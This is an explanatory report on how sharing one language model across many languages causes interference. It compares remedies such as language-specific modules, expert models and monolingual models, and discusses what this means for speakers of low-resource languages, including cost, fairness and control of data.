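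Adding a related language doesn't necessarily undo the harm from a distant one. Wang and colleagues added Marathi to their English–Hindi model and Kannada to their English–Telugu model. Hindi went from 88.3 to 87.8 on entity recognition and from 95.2 to 95.3 on tagging. Telugu went from 76.2 to 76.4 on entity recognition and stayed at 88.7 on tagging. Hindi and Marathi share a script, while Telugu and Kannada use different ones, so sharing a script made no visible difference here.

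When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the models only on English examples, the related languages did improve entity recognition test scores, from 61.4 to 63.5 in Hindi and from 45.2 to 47.6 in Telugu. The researchers suggest that related languages may compete for the same language-specific capacity while also improving what the model learns for all of them. The experiment doesn't show whether Telugu would have done better with Kannada in place of English, because English was always in the mixture.

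The value of a similar partner may also depend on how much text the target language has. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, similar partners helped more than dissimilar ones when the target language had 1 million tokens. With 100 million tokens or more, sharing did harm, and similar partners did slightly more harm than dissimilar ones, a difference that was statistically significant in 7 of 12 comparisons. Chang and colleagues suggest that a similar language has a stronger influence on the model's predictions, which helps while the model is learning basic patterns but can interfere once it is learning finer details that differ between the languages.

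Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found that similar languages were better partners even with 42 billion tokens of target text. Their models were over 40 times larger than Chang and colleagues' largest, so they may have had enough capacity to keep the details of related languages apart. Nobody has tested this by varying model size, corpus size and similarity together at that scale. For a language with around 1 million tokens, similar grammar is the best-supported guide to choosing partners, but it leaves about three quarters of the variation in performance unexplained.

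## Ways to reduce interference and what they cost

Developers can reduce interference by using a larger model or by changing each language's share of training. They can also give each language some layers of its own, or a separate model. Sharing fewer parameters reduces the competition between languages for them, but a model may then learn less about one language from text in others.

### Separate layers for each language

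When Wang and colleagues gave each language separate feed-forward layers, Telugu recovered most of its loss on all three tasks. Across the six languages, the average entity recognition score rose from 84.7 to 86.5, close to the monolingual models' 86.9. But scores for Swahili, which had gained slightly from sharing, fell from 86.1 to 85.4 in entity recognition and from 52.8 to 51.4 in question answering.

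The larger loss was in transfer from English, and for a language without labelled data it outweighs the harm from interference. Many low-resource languages have no labelled examples of a task, so developers fine-tune a shared model on English examples and then use it in the other language. With separate feed-forward layers, the average entity recognition score under this method fell from 57.4 to 13.8, and the question-answering score fell from 40.1 to 1.7. This is probably because fine-tuning on English changes the English layers and the shared ones, but leaves the layers for another language, such as Telugu, untrained on the task.

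### Meta-learned adapters

Wang and colleagues then tried adapters, small extra layers inserted among the shared ones, with a separate set for each language. Adapters trained in the ordinary way made little difference, averaging 85.0 in entity recognition and 57.0 when the labelled examples were in English. An ordinary adapter learns only from its own language's text, so its training does not discourage updates that harm the other language.

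The meta-learned version splits each training step in two. Suppose the current batch is in Telugu. The program first makes a trial update to the shared parameters and measures the resulting loss on held-out text in both Telugu and English. It then adjusts the Telugu adapter in the direction that would have lowered this loss. In the second half of the step, it makes the real update to the shared parameters with the adjusted adapter in place. Over many steps, the adapter should absorb what is specific to Telugu, so that the shared parameters can change in ways that suit both languages.

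The average score rose to 86.1 in entity recognition and to 61.5 with English examples. The table shows the results for Telugu and Swahili.

| Language and task | Trained alone | Shared with English | Separate feed-forward layers | Ordinary adapters | Meta-learned adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, entity recognition | 82.1 | 76.2 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 79.5 |
| Telugu, question answering | 58.2 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 56.2 |
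| Swahili, entity recognition | 85.1 | 86.1 | 85.4 | 86.3 | 86.5 |
| Swahili, question answering | 52.5 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 52.1 | 54.5 |
| Telugu, entity recognition, English examples only | – | 45.2 | 12.5 | 44.7 | 50.1 |
| Swahili, entity recognition, English examples only | – | 64.8 | 9.7 | 64.4 | 67.3 |

With meta-learned adapters, Swahili did better than its monolingual model, but Telugu was still 2 to 3 points below its own. A developer with labelled Telugu data would therefore do better to train on Telugu alone. The method also needs more computing resources for training. An exact calculation of the adapter's update would double the memory needed, so Wang and colleagues used an approximation. They tested the method only in small bilingual models.

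### Modules built in from the start

In *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*, Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) applied a similar idea to as many as 75 languages. Their model, X-MOD, has 270 million shared parameters and a module of 7 million parameters for each language, spread across all the layers. Text uses only the shared parameters and its own language's module, so adding modules increases storage but not the computing needed per token. The model has about 690 million parameters with 60 languages and would have over 7 billion with 1,000.

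Pfeiffer and colleagues also trained a comparison model with a single module that all the languages shared. As they added languages, they lengthened training so that the original 13 got as much text as before. The shared model still got worse, which is good evidence of interference. X-MOD held steady or improved slightly.

With 60 languages, X-MOD raised the average entity recognition score from 58.8 to 62.8. It also raised average accuracy on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, from 72.5% to 73.5%. Swahili gained much more than average, rising from 57.2 to 73.4 in entity recognition and from 62.1% to 66.9% on XNLI. Its XNLI gain is more reliable because the entity recognition data comes from WikiAnn, an unreliable dataset. Tamil lost 1.4 points in entity recognition.

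All these scores come from models fine-tuned only on English, the setting in which separate feed-forward layers had failed badly. X-MOD keeps a shared feed-forward layer alongside each module. Pfeiffer and colleagues froze the modules during fine-tuning, so the model could store what it learned about the task only in parameters that all languages share. After fine-tuning, they replaced the English module with the target language's.

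The smallest languages may benefit least from having their own modules. Results were less stable with 75 languages than with 60, and Pfeiffer and colleagues suspect the reason is that the 15 added languages have extremely little text. A module starts with random parameters and changes only when the model trains on its language. If the model rarely does, the module stays close to random, and all the language's text still has to pass through it.

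A developer can also add a language later by training a new module and vocabulary while freezing everything else, which leaves the existing languages unaffected. Languages added this way scored about as well on XNLI as languages included from the start. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested this with languages such as German, Japanese and Urdu, and left languages with very little text to future work.

However, the modules have to be present during pretraining. When Pfeiffer and colleagues added adapters to an ordinary shared model after pretraining, it scored about the same as without them. They conclude that adapters can't undo the harm interference does to the shared parameters, though they tried only one training schedule.

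### A separate expert for each group of languages

In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models*, Blevins, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2024) separated the languages completely by making several copies of the 1.7-billion-parameter XGLM and training each copy further on different languages. They call the resulting set of experts X-ELM. They compared it with a single copy trained further on all 16 languages, using the same total of 10.5 billion tokens.

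The table gives perplexity, where lower is better. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Language | Original XGLM | One model for all 16 languages | Eight experts, two languages each | Sixteen experts, one language each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 19.85 | 18.70 | 18.32 | 16.43 |
| Urdu | 14.38 | 13.45 | 12.60 | 12.65 |
| Hindi | 18.28 | 14.28 | 11.25 | 13.86 |
| English | 14.37 | 12.88 | 12.78 | 13.27 |
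| Average of all 16 | 14.74 | 12.97 | 12.19 | 12.94 |

Blevins and colleagues paired 16 languages by their linguistic features and trained an expert on each pair. All 16 did better with these experts than with the single model, and 15 did better than with an expert of their own. The exception was Swahili, which the method had paired with Vietnamese, a distant language.

Much of Swahili's improvement could come from more training in Swahili. Swahili makes up 0.05% of the corpus, so if the single model was trained on the languages in their natural proportions, it got only about 5 million Swahili tokens, while the Swahili expert got about 650 million. The two-language experts have a similar advantage over the one-language experts, because each trained on twice as many tokens. Every expert also began as a copy of XGLM, so even the one-language experts had already been through shared pretraining.

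Blevins and colleagues report that the improvement in text prediction carries over to other tasks, though the gains are small. After training on twice as many tokens, the expert for Swahili and Vietnamese scored 40.6% on XNLI in Swahili, compared with 39.6% for the single model. In choosing the right ending for a Swahili story, the expert scored 60.3% and the single model 58.6%. The original XGLM, without further training, scored 43.6% on XNLI and 60.1% on the story test, so the expert improved on it only on the story test, by 0.2 points. The single model did worse than the original on both, and Blevins and colleagues suggest that the quality of the new training text may be the cause.

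X-ELM is better suited to adding languages. To add Azerbaijani, Blevins and colleagues copied the expert that handled Turkish and trained the copy on both languages. This gave a perplexity of 32.7 in Azerbaijani, compared with 65.7 when they trained the single model on all the new languages and their partners together. Hebrew gained about as much from starting with an Arabic expert, while Polish and Swedish gained little. Adding a language this way leaves the existing experts unchanged, whereas the single model got worse at the languages left out of the extra training.

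The main drawback is storage, since sixteen experts have about 27 billion parameters in total. Each expert also gets worse at languages outside its own group. About 95% of the experts were worse than XGLM at predicting Urdu, compared with 25% for English. Any single expert could therefore work poorly for a speaker who mixes Urdu with another language.

Dag and colleagues point out that X-MOD and X-ELM both tie capacity to languages chosen in advance. Mixture-of-experts models instead learn during training which expert should process each token, but some experts still end up serving a single language. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports that switching off such experts in the later layers often made a model answer in a dominant or closely related language. Low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili were affected most.

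### Small models for one language

A monolingual model removes interference between languages. For *Goldfish*, Chang and colleagues trained 1,154 monolingual models, each with its own tokenizer. The models have 39 million parameters for corpora of 5 or 10 megabytes and 125 million for larger ones. Training stopped after ten passes over the data because models trained on the smallest corpora often overfit beyond that.

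These monolingual models did better than every multilingual model in the comparison in 98 of 204 languages, but the multilingual models performed poorly in many of those languages. Chang and colleagues also built bigram models, which predict each token from only the previous one, using counts of how often the two occur together. These simple models predicted text better than the 4.5-billion-parameter version of XGLM in 24 of 102 languages, and better than the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM in 20 of 46. The monolingual models beat the bigram models in every language. A shortage of text partly explains the multilingual models' failures. For example, BLOOM's training data included only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, which has 8 million speakers.

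Small models also take little computing to train. Training all 1,154 took less than 1/1,900 of the computing used for GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. For 215 of the 350 languages, they were the first publicly available monolingual models that generate text.

A monolingual model can't learn from related languages, which Chang and colleagues expect would have improved the results. Monolingual models are also somewhat weaker at tasks that depend less on grammar. In choosing the right ending for a story, where guessing scores 50%, they averaged 52.3%, while Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 averaged 58.5%. The 7.5-billion-parameter version of XGLM covers only 30 languages, all fairly high-resource, and the monolingual models predicted text better than it did in just two of them.

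### Models for one region

A developer can train a model for a group of low-resource languages, as a middle option between a model for one language and a model for a hundred. In *Small Data?*, Ogueji, Zhu and Lin (2021) did this with AfriBERTa, a masked language model for 11 African languages. Its corpus has 109 million tokens, compared with 164 billion for XLM-R. The text comes mostly from BBC News and includes no high-resource language.

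The table compares entity recognition scores for the largest version of AfriBERTa (126 million parameters) and a version of XLM-R (270 million) on MasakhaNER, a newer dataset for African languages.

| Language | Text in XLM-R | Text in AfriBERTa | XLM-R score | AfriBERTa score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 1.60 GB | 0.19 GB | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Amharic | 0.80 GB | 0.21 GB | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Hausa | 0.30 GB | 0.15 GB | 89.4 | 90.2 |
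| Igbo | none | 0.04 GB | 84.5 | 87.4 |
| Yoruba | none | 0.03 GB | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | none | 0.05 GB | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| Luo | none | none | 75.1 | 70.2 |
| Wolof | none | none | 64.4 | 61.8 |

AfriBERTa did better in Swahili, Amharic and Hausa with an eighth to a half as much text in each language. This suggests that a low-resource language doesn't always need a high-resource partner. The comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from less interference, because AfriBERTa also had a vocabulary built for its own languages and text that Ogueji and colleagues cleaned by hand.

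XLM-R did better than AfriBERTa in Luo and Wolof, which neither model had trained on, and in Nigerian Pidgin, which takes much of its vocabulary from English. A regional model therefore loses some of the breadth that helps with languages missing from its training data. Over all ten languages in the test, the two models were almost level, at 79.2 for XLM-R and 79.1 for AfriBERTa.

### Enlarging an English model before adapting it

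If a shortage of capacity causes interference, a developer could enlarge a small English model to make room for another language. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) tested this in 12 languages, with corpora ranging from 75 million tokens for Northern Sámi to 64 billion for Swedish.

They began with an English model of 180 million parameters. Their method of enlargement doubles the width of the layers by copying the existing weights, with a little noise so that the copies can develop differently. The result has 572 million parameters and at first makes essentially the same predictions as the small model. They compared three procedures:

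- training the small model on the target language
- enlarging it and then training it on the target language
- enlarging it, training it further in English, and only then training it on the target language

The measure in the next table compares how well a model predicts a paragraph with how well an English model predicts the paragraph's English translation. A score of 1 means the two models do equally well. The figures are average changes from the small model, calculated from the published results.

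| Target-language text | Languages | Enlarged, then target language | Enlarged, then English, then target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75M–230M tokens | Northern Sámi, Shona, Zulu, Faroese | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| 0.85B–4.3B | Southern Pashto, Central Kurdish, Swahili, Icelandic | +0.02 | +0.03 |
| 16B–64B | Estonian, Finnish, Persian, Swedish | +0.08 | +0.09 |

Enlarging the model helped most in languages with plentiful text. In the four languages with the least text, enlarging it directly made it slightly worse, because there was too little text to train the new parameters. Training those parameters on English first turned the loss into a small gain. A developer needs to do the English training only once and can then adapt the enlarged model to any number of languages, but each adapted model is still three times as large and so takes more storage and compute.

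Glocker and colleagues also trained models on all 12 languages together. These shared models made the same number of passes over the smaller languages' text as the one-language models did, so the comparison is a fairly direct test of sharing. The shared models did worse in most languages on grammar and on predicting single sentences. But Northern Sámi, the smallest, gained the most consistently of the target languages, and several other low-resource languages gained in predicting whole paragraphs. The shared models were also much better at recognising a text's topic in five of the smaller languages. Every model was first trained in English, so none of these comparisons includes a true monolingual baseline.

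### Fine-tuning a shared model or starting from scratch

A developer who wants a model for one language can train it from scratch or fine-tune an existing multilingual model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages, using models with 2 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model was ahead at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

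No low-resource language has close to 144 billion tokens of text. Even Swedish has less than half of that in the collection Glocker and colleagues used. Reaching the lower end of the range would take 187 passes over the 770 million tokens of Swahili in the corpus behind *ATLAS*, and 14,400 passes for a language with 10 million tokens. A model of this size would overfit long before then. In practice, a large model for these languages should therefore start from shared pretraining, even if that pretraining involved some interference.

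The exact crossover depends on which multilingual model the developer starts from. Longpre and colleagues compare models of equal size and don't account for repeated text in this comparison. A much smaller monolingual model, like those in *Goldfish*, might work better for a small language, but Chang and colleagues compared theirs with multilingual models that served many languages at once. Neither study compares a small monolingual model with a large multilingual one fine-tuned on the same few million tokens.

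Fine-tuning may succeed where late adapters failed because it changes all the parameters, including any that interference has damaged. However, the model can forget other languages, and each language needs its own full copy of the model. *Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2022) notes both drawbacks. Some developers accept them. *BuzzASR* (2026), for example, introduces more than 100 speech recognition models, each made by adapting Whisper to a single language. *Modular Monolingual Adaptation using Pretrained Language Models* (2026) proposes a compromise that uses a new tokenizer for the target language and does not always retrain the whole model.

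Continued training can help even when the only text available is a translation of the New Testament, which is roughly 180,000 words long in English. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Ebrahimi and Kann adapted XLM-R this way. Entity recognition improved by 6.3 points and part-of-speech tagging by 17.7%, and continued training did better than more complex methods when text was scarce.

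## What interference means for speakers of under-resourced languages

A chatbot may answer poorly in Hausa because its model was trained on too little Hausa text, or because training on many other languages reduced what the model learned from that text. A Hausa speaker who gets a poor answer can't tell which is the cause. More text would help with the first problem, and a larger or more specialised model with the second.

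### How well AI systems serve different languages

English accounted for 42.6% of the pages in a large web crawl in February 2026, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*. No other language had more than 6.2%. The number of speakers a language has does not reliably predict how much text is available in it. Catalan, Finnish and Swedish count as high-resource languages, but Hausa does not, even though it has 94 million speakers in Nigeria.

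The World Bank also cites a study in which language models were about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. The tests covered language understanding, mathematics and general knowledge. The study dates from January 2025 or earlier, so its models are now old. The World Bank notes that newer models do increasingly well in languages such as the 13 official languages of Mali.

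More recent models still show a wide gap in grammar. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested six families of models, including Google's Gemma 4, in 101 languages. The models had to prefer a correct sentence to a slightly altered wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. After pretraining alone, the largest model in each family averaged 97.9% in the seven languages with the most web text and 65.3% in the 36 with the least. Those 36 include dead languages such as Gothic, so their average only partly reflects how well the models serve living speakers.

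Speakers of low-resource languages may also pay more for worse results. The United Nations Development Programme calls this a "double tax" in *Building Safer AI for All Languages*. Companies often charge for AI by the token, so if a model splits an Amharic sentence into three times as many tokens as its English translation, the Amharic speaker pays three times as much.

Language is only one of the barriers to using AI, and removing all interference would not help people who can't afford to go online. *Inequalities in Use of and Exposure to Artificial Intelligence* (Mahler, Wang and Weber, 2026) reports that ChatGPT received nearly 50 times as many visits per internet user from high-income countries as from low-income countries in May 2025. In low-income countries, a mobile package with 5 gigabytes of data costs more than 15% of the average person's budget.

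### Scarce text or interference?

Measuring interference requires comparing a shared model with a monolingual one trained on the same target-language text, and none of these figures comes from such a comparison. Suppose a shared model answers 90% of questions correctly in English and 50% in a low-resource language. If the monolingual model scores 45% in that language, sharing has helped, and the 40-point gap has other causes, such as scarce or noisy text. If the monolingual model scores 60%, interference accounts for 10 of the 40 points.

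In the controlled experiments, sharing mostly helps languages with around 1 million tokens, so removing the other languages from the model would probably make it slightly worse for them. Wu and Dredze found that monolingual models also did badly with very little text, and recommended collecting more text or finding pretraining methods that need less.

Collecting more text for a language can make interference more likely, because sharing a model with other languages helps less as the corpus grows. Speakers would still be much better off than before, but they might then benefit from a different remedy, such as a larger model or one trained only on their language.

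### When the average improves and a small language gets worse

Developers often judge a shared model by its average loss, weighted by how much text each language has. The next table uses invented figures for a three-language model before and after a change in training.

| Language | Share of text | Speakers | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 90% | 400M | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| Medium | 9.9% | 50M | 3.00 | 2.98 |
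| Small | 0.1% | 50M | 4.00 | 4.60 |
| Average weighted by text | | | 2.55 | 2.50 |
| Average weighted by speakers | | | 2.70 | 2.72 |
| Average with equal weights | | | 3.17 | 3.34 |

The average weighted by text improves even though the model becomes much worse in the small language, where its perplexity per token rises from about 55 to about 99. That language has only a thousandth of the weight in the average, although its 50 million speakers are a tenth of the total.

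Weighting by speakers or by language reveals the harm in this example, but any average can hide a loss in one language behind gains in others. In *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025) compared 13 model versions on 11 multilingual datasets and found that better overall performance did not necessarily mean greater fairness across languages. Publishing results for every language would let speakers check the result for their own language.

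There is also more than one way to define fairness. *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (2023) defines a model as linguistically fair if its loss is the same in every language. By that standard, a model with a loss of 4.60 in all three languages would be perfectly fair, though it would be no better for speakers of the small language and much worse for everyone else. (Because of differences in tokenization, equal losses needn't mean equal quality either.)

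A developer could instead give priority to the worst-served language, which would rule out the change in the table. Or the developer could require that no language do worse than it would in a monolingual model. Measuring interference shows whether a shared model meets this second requirement, but a model that meets it can still be too poor to use in some languages.

### Including small languages in a shared model

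Developers and funders can put every language in one model, give small languages extra training, build dedicated models or pay for new text. They can combine these options, but all of them draw on the same money, computing and staff.

Including every language in a shared model is the cheapest way to offer some coverage. A language with 50,000 speakers is unlikely to attract a large model of its own, but in a shared model it benefits from whatever the developer builds for everyone else. When the training data keeps its natural proportions, adding small languages barely worsens answers for speakers of the large ones, but the small languages get so little training that their own speakers get poor answers. Those speakers may not always notice because, as the World Bank warns, confident and expert-sounding output can hide a model's poor fit. Funders could also see less need for anything better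 once a company lists a language as supported.

How much interference matters to speakers depends on what they would use otherwise. If a university already offers a good Yoruba model, people who switch to a shared model with worse Yoruba lose something. If nobody would otherwise build a Yoruba model, a shared one can be a clear gain despite some interference. Many people could also use the shared model in a second language such as French. For them, support for their first language is useful only if it serves them better than using the model in French, but people who speak only their first language don't have that option.

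A shared model is better than no model only if it is good enough for the task. A chatbot that misunderstands one question in five might still help someone draft a letter, but it could be worse than nothing for someone asking about a child's dose of medicine. Comparing the shared model with a monolingual one is still useful to developers and funders, because it shows whether they could serve speakers better with the text they already have.

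Giving small languages extra training can make a model worse for speakers of other languages. The effect on English can be small, but a medium-sized language such as Czech can suffer more in a small model, and many medium-sized languages also have speakers who are poor. Suppose extra training lowers the small language's loss by 0.40 and raises the large one's by 0.05. If the small language has 50 million speakers and the large one 400 million, the total benefit across speakers equals the total harm. Someone who adds up the effects would be indifferent, while someone who gives priority to the worst-served would choose the extra training. A company whose paying customers mostly use the large language would probably decide against it.

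This calculation uses loss to measure benefit to people, but loss is only a rough measure of that. Reducing loss by 0.40 could make a useless model usable or leave it useless, and users of the large language might never notice an increase of 0.05. If training has already repeated the small corpus too often, speakers of the other languages would lose something and nobody would benefit. Testing models on real tasks with speakers of both languages would show more than comparing losses.

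### Dedicated models and Lelapa AI's criticism

A dedicated model avoids competition with distant languages and gives its builders control over the tokenizer, the training text and the tests. Nayyar of the World Bank told The National (2026) that models trained from scratch on local languages and dialects now perform better in those languages than "some of the other models". The comparison is vague, and the better performance could come from better training text, less interference, or both.

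The resources needed to build a language model vary enormously. India's government gave the company Sarvam AI access to more than 4,000 advanced chips for six months, according to the World Bank, and in February 2026 Sarvam launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. That access amounts to more than 17 million chip-hours. All the tiny models in Chang and colleagues' corpus-size experiment together took about a thousandth of that time, but models that small can do far less. Adapting an existing model takes less computing than training a new one, but it still takes many people. Latam-GPT, which builds on Meta's Llama 3, involved nearly 200 professionals in 15 countries.

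Governments, donors or investors pay for these models, and someone must keep paying to maintain them. A small community can't spread that cost as widely as a country with hundreds of millions of speakers. The World Bank advises most developing countries to adapt existing AI instead of trying to build the most advanced models.

A dedicated model can also work poorly for some speakers of its own language. In one study that the World Bank cites, replacing one key word in a formal Arabic sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%. An Arabic model trained on formal writing could have the same problem even with no other language in its training data.

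Lelapa AI, which builds language technology for African languages, argues that models covering a great many languages often work poorly for the smaller ones. In *The Multilingual Scaling Myth*, a post on the company's blog, Shikwambane (2026) argues that languages compete for limited capacity, that those with large datasets tend to get more of it, and that models for related languages often do better with less computing. Lelapa has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it develops InkubaLM, an alternative that covers several African languages.

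The post gives no figures of its own and relies on *The Less the Merrier? Investigating Language Representation in Multilingual Models*, which analysed popular models and tested them on text generation and entity recognition. The main finding Shikwambane reports is that models designed by communities around related languages are often better at distinguishing between languages of the same family. This is narrower than the claim that large multilingual models fail small languages, because a model could separate two related languages well internally and still answer questions badly in both. Existing models also differ in training text, tokenizers and size, so comparing them can't show how much of any difference between them comes from the number of languages.

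Adding languages to a model of fixed size can worsen interference, while adding parameters usually reduces it, yet Shikwambane's title treats more languages and bigger models as parts of the same problem. The advice to group related languages has better support, including AfriBERTa's results in African languages, though AfriBERTa's developers had also cleaned their text by hand.

### Paying for new text

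New text helps both shared and dedicated models, and it remains useful when today's models are obsolete. It also addresses the shortage of text, which is the larger problem for most small languages, since sharing helps a language with 1 million tokens at most as much as about a third more text would.

Malawi's National Language Data Trust suggests that text and recordings can be cheap where archives already exist. The trust, a partnership between a World Bank programme and a Malawian research network, made 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. These expanded the available audio in Chichewa, the country's most common language, from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The World Bank gives a preliminary cost of less than $10 an hour, which would be under $100,000 for 10,000 hours. At 150 words a minute, 10,000 hours of continuous speech would contain 90 million words, or well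 over 100 million tokens.

A text model could use those words only after someone transcribed them, and broadcasts also contain music and repetition, so the usable amount would be smaller. Even a tenth of those words would be far more than many languages have. But the method requires broadcasters with years of recordings. Most African languages have fewer than 10 hours of usable, clearly licensed audio.

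Where there is no archive, speakers have to produce new material, and they may do much of this work unpaid. The World Bank reports that most community-led efforts rely on volunteers and have limited, unpredictable funding. Barker (2026) reports in *Africa's AI challenge* that Togo has asked its citizens to contribute texts, recordings and translations for AI models. Paying contributors would spread the burden more fairly, but the money could otherwise go to teachers or clinics. Speakers also don't benefit from a corpus until someone builds a tool with it.

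### Grammar lost after pretraining

Most people use a model only after post-training, in which a developer teaches a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The training examples are mostly in high-resource languages. Post-training changes parameters that all the languages share, so it can harm the model's performance in a low-resource language even if pretraining did not.

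Chen and Jumelet compared models before and after this stage. The table gives average accuracy for the largest model in each family. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the last column, calculated from these averages, shows how much of the accuracy above that level each model lost.

| Web text in the language | Languages | Before | After | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
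| Over 100B tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1B–100B | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10M–1B | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| 10M or less | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that low-resource languages lose the most. These languages did lose the largest share of their above-chance accuracy, but they lost the fewest percentage points because the models had learned so little of their grammar to begin with.

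A second analysis supports their conclusion. Chen and Jumelet compared questions on which a model had been equally confident before post-training, because a model might lose more correct answers in low-resource languages simply because it was less sure of them. They also controlled for features such as the type of grammar. In every family, the odds of losing a correct answer were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the languages with the least text than in those with the most.

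The loss varied widely between model families. It averaged 1.4% of above-chance accuracy for TinyAya, a small model designed for many languages, and 30.9% for the largest Gemma 4 model, counting only languages that started above chance. A heavy loss is therefore avoidable, but the developers don't publish enough about their methods to show how. Part of the measured loss may come from the test format, because Chen and Jumelet gave the pretrained models plain sentences and the post-trained models the same sentences in a chat format. The test covers only grammatical agreement, such as choosing "details remain" over "details remains".

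Some of the missing grammar seems recoverable. When Chen and Jumelet put a short introduction in the target language before each sentence, accuracy rose most in low-resource languages. Still, a developer who checks for interference only at the end of pretraining could miss harm that reaches users. Adding post-training examples in these languages might reduce that harm, but speakers would have to write or check them.

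### Who controls language data?

Developers can use new text only if its owners agree, and the terms affect which models improve. Malawi's trust offers its data to researchers for noncommercial use. Under those terms, a company can't use the data to improve a commercial chatbot's Chichewa, which may stay worse as a result. The trust has developed a paid subscription for commercial users, which would compensate the creators and help cover the trust's costs.

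Other licences set different conditions. More than 2,500 Māori people recorded speech for a recognition tool under the Kaitiakitanga License, which allows use only for the benefit of the Māori people and forbids surveillance. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License lets users in Africa and other developing countries reuse data within those regions, but users elsewhere must also pay royalties or provide other benefits. The World Bank describes the disagreement behind such terms: making data open lets many people build on it and can prevent a few companies from controlling it, but the companies with the most computing power are best placed to profit from it.

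Restrictions on data use can therefore leave speakers with a worse commercial model today while giving their community more bargaining power. They may also favour models dedicated to their language, if local researchers can use text that large companies can't. Community members may disagree about this trade-off, and consent from the people who made the recordings doesn't settle it, because the language also belongs to others.

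Funders and advocacy groups have begun to set standards for involving the whole community. The Lacuna Fund's *Community Engagement Framework for Machine Learning Datasets* (2024) calls for getting the consent of affected communities and preparing them to take full ownership of the datasets. The Coalition on Digital Impact (CODI) announced a broader framework in *A New Framework to Help Every Language Thrive in AI*. It is meant to help communities work out how well AI represents their language, what data they would need for the tools they want, whether online search, translation or something more advanced, and how to keep control of that data. CODI plans to turn the framework into a practical toolkit.

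On September 21, 2026, 60 organisations announced a joint commitment to improve AI in under-represented languages. They want the estimated 3.4 billion speakers of these languages to be able to use AI in their own language and voice within five years. The Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, the World Bank Group, CODI and Lelapa AI among the signatories. The organisations plan to build shared datasets, measure progress, turn the data into working tools and protect privacy and consent.

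The full statement, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, says that "the barrier is no longer the technology" and calls for good data collected with consent. This fits the evidence that scarce text is usually a bigger problem than interference for the smallest languages. The claim about technology is more convincing for Hausa, whose many speakers could supply plenty of text, than for a language with a few thousand speakers. Researchers have not yet shown how to build a capable model from a few million tokens, with or without partner languages.

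The commitment also has to reconcile open data with community control. The signatories want every developer to be able to use shared data under open licences, but they also promise to respect data sovereignty. Data available only for noncommercial use, like Malawi's, would not normally count as open. The signatories have left the coalition's governance to be worked out over the coming year.

The statement sets no minimum standard for how well the tools must work, and it defines its goal as a number of people. The speakers of a language with 10,000 speakers make up about 0.0003% of 3.4 billion people, so the coalition could report almost complete success while leaving out thousands of small languages. Reporting results for each language, as well as the total number of people reached, would show which languages the coalition had missed.
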